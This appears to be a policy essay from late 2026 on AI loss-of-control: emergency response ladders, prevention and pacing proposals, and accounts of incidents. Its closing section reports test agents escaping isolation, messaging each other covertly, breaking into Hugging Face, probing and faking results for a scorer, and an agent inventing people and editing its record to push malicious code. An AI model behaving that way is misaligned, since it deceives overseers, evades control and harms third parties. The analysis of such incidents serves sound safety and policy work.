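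His second division separates the extremely costly incidents into *adversarial* ones, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and *accidental* ones, in which people lose control because of how systems and institutions interact. For example, trading agents might react to each other faster than anyone can intervene, or a country might depend on AI for so long that nobody remembers how to run its infrastructure without it.

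An adversary adapts to the response, so Gruetzemacher wants officials to respond in escalating steps. They would start with narrow measures and move to broader ones, each requiring approval from a higher authority. They would keep each step in force until they had verified that the threat was gone. He borrows the escalation ladder from Cold War nuclear strategy but uses it more to keep measures proportionate than to send signals to an opponent.

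Accidental incidents usually stop once someone breaks the connection that feeds them, so Gruetzemacher matches them with *circuit breakers*, which are automatic cut-offs set up in advance that trip at a fixed threshold and can be reset. For example, US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, without anyone first having to work out why prices are falling. If the breaker itself fails, the connection should stay off. He argues that a government can install such devices now with little political difficulty, but that authority for the harsher escalating steps would require the kind of decision that states normally reserve for national security.

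Finally, he sorts the measures into three classes by how much they disrupt.

| Class | Scale | Example for an adversarial incident | Example for an accidental incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Staff isolate the system and monitor it more closely | A kill switch stops agents that exceed a set rate of activity |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on networks, data centres or robots | Authorities shut down cloud regions and cut network links | A regulator orders AI systems in several sectors to stop, and a prepared plan divides the national network |
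| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Authorities cut power and industrial production, and accept catastrophic harm to avoid something worse | Several countries shut systems down together and disconnect their infrastructure from each other |

His example of a Class 0 incident, published in May 2026, is an agent that spreads malware from a data centre until its operators notice and terminate it. The operators then stop testing the model or test it somewhere more secure. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. As the example shows, "Class 0" describes the response, and the damage may still be considerable.

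Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to fall just above Class 0. Once an AI system has spread beyond one data centre, it has probably spread to many, so closing two or three won't be enough. This is a good argument for early planning, because officials may have to go from having one company shut down its system to imposing national restrictions, with very little in between.

He suggests deciding when to move up a class by comparing the damage from the incident with the damage the measure would do. As he words it, a measure becomes justified once society's losses exceed roughly what the measure would cost. That seems too late for anything that spreads. Suppose closing a cloud region would cost $2 billion, and an agent has done $100 million of damage so far but has a 10% chance of causing $50 billion more. The expected further loss is $5 billion. If closing the region would reliably prevent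 that loss, the government should act now, even though the damage so far is only a twentieth of the cost.

For adversarial incidents, the appropriate measures also depend on how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself. A swarm of fairly simple agents is hard to eradicate because it runs on millions of devices. A very capable system that has only just escaped still depends, for a short time, on a few identifiable computers. Gruetzemacher calls this period the "self-exfiltration window". The chance to act within it is the strongest reason to prepare phone numbers and legal powers years in advance.

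His treatment of accidents is less convincing. It includes "slow capture", his term for people losing control over years as they come to depend on AI and their own skills fade. Circuit breakers trip when something moves too fast or crosses a fixed threshold, and slow capture may never do either. A yearly drill in running the water plant by hand would probably be a better safeguard.

He acknowledges much of what is missing. He leaves out detection and verification, although every response depends on them. The boundaries between his classes are unclear, and he doesn't explain how officials would tell an adversarial incident from an accidental one as it happens. He concedes that the difference between circuit breakers and escalating steps needs more work before anyone could use it. He also leaves out international coordination, while acknowledging that no country could manage a widely distributed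 system without either getting other countries' help or violating their sovereignty. This is the most serious omission for country C, whose problem is on a server in B.

### How RAND and Apollo Research differ

The British government commissioned the RAND study, according to the House of Lords Library. Somani and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Their definition doesn't require that regaining control be extremely costly. The break-in at Hugging Face could arguably count as loss of control under their definition, but not under Gruetzemacher's if OpenAI could simply stop its agents.

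*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, divides loss of control into three degrees. Stix and colleagues took 12 scenarios from the literature and placed each by its severity and by how hard it would be to interrupt, using economic damage as a stand-in for both. "Deviation" covers incidents too small or too brief to cause the economic damage at which the US government treats an event as national. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. An AI that permanently sidelined humanity without killing it would be "impossible" to recover from in Gruetzemacher's terms, but Stix and colleagues exclude such disempowerment as too uncertain for their method.

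The choice of definition affects how a government responds to an incident. If it activates its emergency plan under a narrow definition, it may wait until the self-exfiltration window has closed. If it uses a broad one, it will summon ministers for incidents like the 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, and they will soon stop responding. It would be sensible to use a broad definition to decide what companies report and a narrow one to decide when the state may shut things down. Stix and colleagues' degrees are well suited to this.

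Somani and colleagues also give different advice, concentrating on the early steps, where Gruetzemacher offers least. They want governments to agree with developers on a definition and on criteria for detection, track compute, consider mandatory incident reporting, and protect employees who raise the alarm. Developers would write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. Their study gives much less detail than Gruetzemacher's about which infrastructure to shut down and in what order.

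Stix and colleagues focus mostly on the time before an incident. They examine the opportunities that people give an AI system, and set aside its capabilities and propensities because researchers understand these poorly. At the water utility, managers would first recognise that the pumps are a high-stakes setting, then ask whether an AI agent that predicts demand needs any connection to the pump controls. If it does, they might let it read the settings but not change them.

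Stix and colleagues also give a reason to plan that doesn't depend on AI turning hostile. They expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI into ever more important systems, until society reaches what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which AI has, or could get, enough access that misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction could cause loss of control. Even if researchers learned to give AI the right goals, malfunctions would remain, so governments would still need emergency plans that are easy to activate. Stix and colleagues don't estimate how likely any scenario is. The weakest part of their argument is probably the assumption that countries will give in to this pressure. A government could forbid AI agents from controlling pumps, as some countries forbid other dangerous practices that would save money.

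### The plans that exist

In November 2026, Newsweek reported that the United States had drawn up plans for a "black"-level cyberattack. Most of this is not new. Matthews explains in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that the country has had a National Cyber Incident Response Plan since 2016. The cybersecurity agency CISA released a draft update in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025, and Matthews still calls it a draft. Its scale runs from zero (white) to five (black), where black means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. A coordination group would bring the federal agencies together. The FBI would investigate and counter the threat, CISA would give technical help to the victims, and intelligence officials would analyse what they know about the attack.

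The scale ranks incidents by their consequences, so officials can use it before they know whether an AI is responsible. It is less clear who would be in charge. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that CISA is the national coordinator but has no clear authority to direct other agencies in a crisis, and that the coordination group is an informal forum. Private companies own most of the infrastructure and, with some exceptions, don't have to cooperate.

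CSIS recommends giving a lead agency such as CISA more authority and setting up a physical operations centre, where agencies, the armed forces and local governments could work together if digital communications fail. An attack could, for example, disable the network that stores the responders' call list. The recommendation fits a warning in CISA's 2022 guidance, cited by Matthews, that the first two days after a cyberattack could bring confusion, broken communications and lost forensic evidence.

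The UK Government reported in an update on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry that the Cabinet Office has written a central plan for each catastrophic risk, with rough thresholds for when it would take over the response. It is hard to tell from public documents whether AI loss of control has such a plan. In a written answer of February 2026, available in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that the science department's AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. But the 2025 National Risk Register treated AI as a "chronic" risk, a category for medium- and long-term challenges that does not suit an event that may unfold in hours. Andy Burnham then abolished the science department in his first week as prime minister, as RUSI's *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience* notes, so the earlier answers about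 who leads may no longer hold.

British officials may also lack the powers to carry out a plan. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis and relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises that report, which the centre followed in 2026 with a study of how the government could govern loss-of-control risk. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that Burnham's government has since rejected a last-resort power to switch off AI models, arguing that blocking them in Britain would not stop their development or misuse elsewhere. That reasoning is sound for a copy running abroad, but it doesn't help when another country calls about a copy on a British server.

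Britain appears to have started planning. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has called a breach of the country's cyber defences "likely, if not inevitable" and announced work to prepare for serious incidents with autonomous agents, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. The Cabinet Office is also revising its classified emergency plans, known as the War Books, for the first time since 2004, as IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* reports. The plans predate commercial cloud computing, so they presumably need many changes.

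China's State Council listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks in its revised national emergency plan of February 2025. The Chinese system sorts emergencies into four grades of severity, and the grade helps determine which level of government leads the response. The listing therefore gives AI incidents a place in an existing chain of command, but officials who face an escaped model will still need a specific procedure for finding and deleting its copies.

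AI developers would often have to act before any government does. Under California's SB 53, they are expected to identify, respond to and report loss-of-control incidents, but Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that the companies' published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation. None of the guidance gave clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. In 2026, Gruetzemacher was still urging developers to write dedicated loss-of-control plans, with internal circuit breakers and rules for reporting worrying behaviour. Without a threshold, the engineer who first sees something strange has to decide alone, perhaps just before a product launch, whether to alert the chief executive.

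### False confidence

Some critics think that planning the emergency response does harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and they don't believe that people could contain one. If they are right, a containment plan may be worse than none, because ministers who think they can handle an emergency will be more willing to let companies risk one.

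Governments and companies have written such plans before. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called them "fantasy documents", meaning plans for disasters that nobody can control, written mainly to reassure the public. One of his cases is the plan for spills in Alaska, in which the oil industry promised to have equipment at the scene within about five hours. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the equipment took more than twice as long to arrive, and the oil spread along many hundreds of kilometres of coast.

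Gruetzemacher replies that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligent system if they can rely on limits that it can't get round. That is reasonable for a particular switch or lock, but his approach requires a complete list of the ways control could become impossible to regain, and one omission could make it fail. People also have to operate the switches, and he accepts that an AI might persuade them not to, a problem for which he can offer only partial remedies. He also hopes that strong defences would deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. They might, if it calculates its chances, but they would not deter a malfunction.

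A better answer lies in the middle of his range of scenarios. Not every system that escapes will be superintelligent. Gruetzemacher suggests that a weaker one might even take a large risk early if it expects its developer to replace it soon. A plan that works against such a system is worth having even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about stronger ones. The plan should specify where it stops working, and officials should test it. If they call the cloud company in B during an unannounced drill and nobody answers for nine hours, they will have less confidence in the plan but will know a specific problem to fix.

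This doesn't remove the political worry. Gruetzemacher recommends resilience partly because it is easier to achieve than a slowdown in AI development, and a government may well build resilience and then stop. Britain has so far both prepared for incidents and sought international limits. While his ministers worked on the preparations, Burnham called in November 2026 for a G20 agreement to keep AI under human control, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. But calling for an agreement is easy for a government. It would be stronger evidence against the worry if a government with both a good emergency plan and a frontier developer on its territory accepted a limit on what that developer may build.

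## The case that only prevention is enough

Hardening and emergency planning depend on people being able to build something a hostile AI can't get past, such as a one-way link, a mechanical valve or an off switch. Some researchers think this is possible against today's AI agents but not against an AI far more capable than any human. They argue that every defence has a gap its builders can't see, and that such an AI would find it. If they are right, countries can be safe only if nobody builds such an AI, at least for now.

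### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

The best-known version of this case is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. If companies carry on as they are, one of them will build a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task.
2. Nobody will be able to choose what it wants. Developers don't write a model's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training.
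3. Almost whatever it wants, it can get more of it by taking the energy and materials that people live on, and by stopping them from switching it off or building a rival.
4. **If it tries this, people will be unable to stop it.**
5. Developers get only one try. Methods that worked on weaker AI may fail on the first one strong enough to kill everyone, and nobody would survive to correct the mistake.

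They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, so countries have to stop everyone from building one.

People who favour hardening or emergency planning reject premise 4. Buterin expects defenders to have AI about as capable as the attacker's, and Gruetzemacher relies on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. (Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt premise 1.)

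Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premise with an analogy to chess. An ordinary player can't predict which move of the best chess program will beat them, but can be sure of losing. An example from computer security offers some support. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could alter data it had no permission to change by exploiting an electrical side effect in memory chips. A proof that the software was correct would not have ruled out this attack.

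But an AI that finds a gap in one defence still has to get past the others. In chess both sides start with the same pieces, and even the best program loses to a strong player if it starts with few enough. An escaped AI might start with some stolen computing power and no direct way to act in the physical world. How much more it could get depends partly on how many pumps, factories and bank accounts people have already connected to AI, which a country can change. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible the more the world depends on AI.

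The argument can also be worrying without being certain. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says that the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely. His estimate is a personal judgement, but a government that thought a takeover even a tenth as likely would have good reason to consider prevention.

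Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that puts every large collection of AI chips under international monitoring, with a threshold as low as eight of the best 2024 chips. As a last resort, countries would destroy a data centre that broke the rules. Others have proposed milder measures: slower AI development, government supervision, and threats of sabotage between rival states.

### Pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks AI developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so any limit on the pace of AI would bind his own company. He wants developers to slow down because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because he fears that a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months. He thought the calls for a pause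 in 2023 made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need help from governments, since rivals who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify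 it.

In November he added an outline for American legislation. Its most concrete proposal would make companies wait 60–90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones, as the Greek news site InfoCom reports in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government would also be able to block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed set limits without matching improvements in safety.

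A fixed wait between models matters most when progress is fastest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company needs six months to build its next model, and each model halves the time needed for the one after. Five generations then take about 11.6 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375). A 90-day wait between models would stretch that to almost two years, and a 14-day wait to about 13.5 months. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could continue its research with the previous model while it waited.

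Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would give the water utility more time to patch its systems, but it would not reduce the danger that worries Amodei most, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

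A company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers, so it may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. The testers found that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they couldn't judge whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

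Amodei (2026) disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes that careful companies can build it safely. That last belief contradicts premise 2. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it. He wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The request is fair, because if premise 2 is true, a 90-day wait only delays the disaster.

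### State oversight

Two weeks after Amodei's first essay, the research organisation GovAI published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which gives governments a larger role. The paper examines what would happen if AI did most of the work of AI research. Only a few thousand people now work on frontier models. Because a company can copy an AI system that does research and run the copies in parallel, automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, which would then help to build better successors. Years of progress might take months. OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and Microsoft's chief scientific officer are among the co-authors, though InfoCom notes that they signed in a personal capacity.

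The AI pioneers and executives who warn of an "intelligence explosion" also say that it is far from certain. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, lists what could prevent it, including shortages of computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs. They argue for acting early because "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins.

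Chan and colleagues would start with auditors inside AI companies. The companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve, how they divide their research budget, and whether AI takes part in important decisions. If the auditors saw AI's share of the research jump within a month, the government would know about the jump before the resulting model reached the public.

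Their second measure is a limit on how fast capabilities can grow. A regulator would need an agreed test and a maximum gain over some period, and a developer that reached the maximum would have to stop or switch to safety work.

They also want this research to take place on isolated networks. If a developer had run July's tests on computers with no physical connection to the internet, the agents couldn't have reached Hugging Face. Isolation makes research harder, since researchers constantly need outside software and data, and large developers spread their work over many sites. It also protects only against escape. An AI on an isolated network can still deliberately build a flaw into its successor, and the flaw gets out when the company releases the model.

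### Who checks, and what do they measure?

Pacing and state oversight both fail if nobody can tell whether a company is complying. In a July open letter, 1,224 employees of frontier developers wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace AI deliberately, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

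Embedded evaluators are the most promising check inside a company, because they can compare its claims with what its engineers do. But Mowshowitz reports that developers haven't given them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that written risk reports can constrain a company that wants to evade them. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's SB 53 and a separate policy of its own. Evaluators would need the right to publish what they find and an income that doesn't depend on the company they inspect.

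Measuring the pace is harder. In *ModelTalk*, a conversation Schneider published, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. A test stops being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly, and a developer with a limit on its pace has a reason to let its model score badly. A regulator could count chips instead, since they are physical and hard to hide in large numbers. But a fixed limit on chips still lets capability grow if better methods each year double what a chip can achieve.

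Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, offer a more modest version that avoids measuring speed. The government would define in advance the point at which automated research becomes dangerous. Incentives would then push any company that passed this point to move people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that even this would do more good than harm. In an earlier essay, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan stress that slower progress could delay cures for diseases. Their recommendations are therefore mostly preparations, which would do little harm if the danger turns out to be small.

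There are no embedded evaluators across borders. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, told Shapira that the technology to confirm a Chinese slowdown with confidence doesn't exist yet. They also consider a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

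In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose relying on threats instead of agreements. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the position of a state that sees a rival racing towards superintelligence. The state has reason to sabotage the project, because the rival could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Large data centres are difficult to hide or protect, so the rival should expect sabotage and decide not to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

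A state would begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other in advance what would provoke each step. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments.

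Deterrence is difficult because the prize is so large. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and expects to lose 20 if a rival wrecks its project. On average, it gains from trying unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 83% (100 ÷ 120). A government that also feared losing control of its own AI would be easier to deter, but leaders in a race may persuade themselves that their own engineers are careful enough to prevent this.

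Sabotage could also start the conflict it is meant to prevent. A state has to act before its rival finishes, on the basis of secret intelligence about software, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. The state may be wrong about what its rival is building, and the rival may treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a war. Even a successful attack can backfire. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret nuclear weapons programme.

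Hendrycks and colleagues reply that cyberattacks can degrade a project with little diplomatic damage, so states should rarely need missiles. They point out that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage harder to detect. But this also weakens deterrence, because sabotage can't deter a government that mistakes it for a bug. In a crisis, the government may also blame sabotage for an ordinary failure.

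Their better reply is that if states would attack a rival's project anyway, it is safer to agree on the steps beforehand. Chan and colleagues also want governments to clarify how deterrence would work, to avoid unexpected escalation. But this is an argument for managing the threats, and it leaves country C with a new problem. The power station that supplies a foreign data centre may also supply a city, and the cyber tools that states build for sabotage could resemble the military agents that worry Dubber and Lazar.

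### Models that are already public

None of these measures can recall an open-weight model, because thousands of people may have copies and no evaluator, speed limit or threat against a government can reach everyone who has one.

People who favour prevention can reply that the models now available are not superintelligent, and that they are worried about later ones. This is mostly right, but if the frontier companies slowed down, open-weight developers would have time to catch up. If those developers are six months behind and keep their pace while the frontier companies halve theirs, the gap closes in a year. They might slow down too, since they learn much from the leaders. Amodei wants to make that learning harder. He would protect weights and research secrets, restrict the training of models on another company's outputs, and block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, where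 companies develop many of the strongest open-weight models.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium. This would limit a terrorist group's ability to run many copies of a model or train a better one. It wouldn't stop someone from running a few copies on a single server.

A late pause could also fail because of theft. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz quotes Christiano's worry that a company might build a very powerful model, delay its release for safety reasons, and then have it leaked or stolen. Christiano therefore wants companies to pause progress in frontier algorithms now, until their security and safety methods are good enough to continue.

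### Promises and actions by December 2026

The main new commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, which President Trump and six companies signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement with four layers. Companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge. They also promise to keep their models from breaking into other systems. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The accord improves supervision if companies honour it, but it doesn't limit how fast they may develop AI.

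Anthropic has started to work with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for research, while Amodei wants the law to require 60–90 days. Meanwhile, both companies have continued to release frontier models. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Anthropic released two in November (*Страх от загуба на контрол*, 2026).

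Congress has not passed a pace limit. Terry describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). That may change when the Democrats take over both houses in January, though Stanton expects resistance from the White House (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further by proposing a bill to ban superintelligent AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

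The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but not on slowing AI development. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump answered Amodei's first essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

### How resilience supports prevention

Even someone who accepts all five of Yudkowsky and Soares's premises can still support resilience measures to limit the damage from weaker systems while governments negotiate. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for loss of control, and Fist and colleagues want faster work on technologies that help society recover from disruption.

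Resilience also makes a pause easier to bear. If a country's hospitals and power grid can run without AI for a month, its government can agree to a shutdown, or threaten one, without doing intolerable harm. The country also loses less by giving up the next model if its defences, such as a mechanical relief valve at a water utility, work just as well without the newest one.

The Harris brothers expect political leaders to act only after a disaster. In their example, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die, after which Trump and Xi agree to slow down. A grid that restarted within days would save most of those people but might also remove the shock that makes the leaders agree. Leaving the grid fragile for that reason would be perverse. Governments can instead develop ways to verify an agreement now, so that a smaller incident is enough to prompt one and they can check compliance.

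## Can AI agents survive and spread outside their developer's computers?

An AI agent that attacks a water utility needs a model running on computers somewhere, and whoever controls those computers can stop it. If they belong to the developer, country C only has to contact country A. If copies are running on rented or hijacked machines in several countries, C needs help from cloud companies and governments it has never dealt with, and then has to search for undiscovered copies. Most of Gruetzemacher's harsher measures are necessary only in the second situation. The argument for prevention is also much stronger there, because the developer can't simply switch the agent off.

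In the best-documented incidents of 2026, agents broke into computers they weren't supposed to reach, but the models stayed where their operators were running them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet, but the isolation failed. The dates below come from accounts by OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR.

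| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start to leave each other messages, and some reach the internet |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; OpenAI's on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| July 4–7 | Agents overload an internal service; OpenAI finds that they had taken it over, repairs it and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
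| July 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online |
| July 11 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 12 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigates an alert on its own systems and finds the connection |
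| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the family of models responsible, and finds one last version on July 29 |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, reports the scale of the attack. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Many had received an impossible task, since the creators of ExploitGym estimate that nobody can break 30–40% of its targets in the intended way.

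Hugging Face believed that the hundreds of agents that attacked the company wanted to steal the solutions. METR concluded that they had already worked out how to produce the right answers and mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check.

OpenAI counts 41 production servers on which the agents ran their own code. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one of these servers to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of their actions, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests.

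The damage could have been much worse, because Hugging Face distributes models and software to developers worldwide, and a hidden change to a popular model or software package would have spread to everyone who downloaded it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no sign of tampering with public models and verified that its published software was clean. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later analysis, thought the agent was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

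The agents' ability to survive depended mainly on what they took and where they were running. OpenAI describes them taking credentials, data and source code, but not the weights of any model. They left small programs on Hugging Face's servers and used another company's customer's rented container as a base, but those programs only fetched instructions and returned results. The decisions came from models that OpenAI was running, so OpenAI could have stopped the attack at any time by stopping its test.

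OpenAI didn't stop the agents because it didn't know they were attacking Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only a week after it ended. Most of the agents had stopped early on July 12, probably because an outside process killed them, though METR couldn't identify it. Hugging Face removed the others without knowing whose they were.

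The last agents hardly resisted. METR found one that misread an error message as a sign that a service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another posted on the message board that a stolen credential no longer worked. These agents were trying to pass a test, and continuing to run would have helped them only as far as the test required. The events of July are therefore good evidence of how well agents can break into systems, but much weaker evidence of how well they could survive if they tried as hard to do that.

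METR's findings cover only July 7–13. The transcripts were so long that METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them, and METR can't rule out that this model misled it. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments in fooling the scorer.

### Other incidents, real and simulated

Two weeks later, something similar happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. No agent broke out of its test environment, but in 10 runs an agent used the open internet to act against real people or organisations, in 19 separate ways.

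Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone objected, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases the agent failed only because a human was alert.

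The figures imply that 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds (21%), compared with 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates aren't reliable for either model because some runs had a faulty prompt that made the task look unsolvable, and the runs weren't independent, since some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left.

The unauthorized activity began on July 25, and the institute's security team noticed it on July 28. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Like OpenAI, the institute controlled the environment the agents were working in.

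Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one had broken into three real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that this happened during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April. A malicious software package written by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. This is closer to spreading than anything in the British tests because the agent's code ran on other people's computers, although those computers ran only the package and not the model itself.

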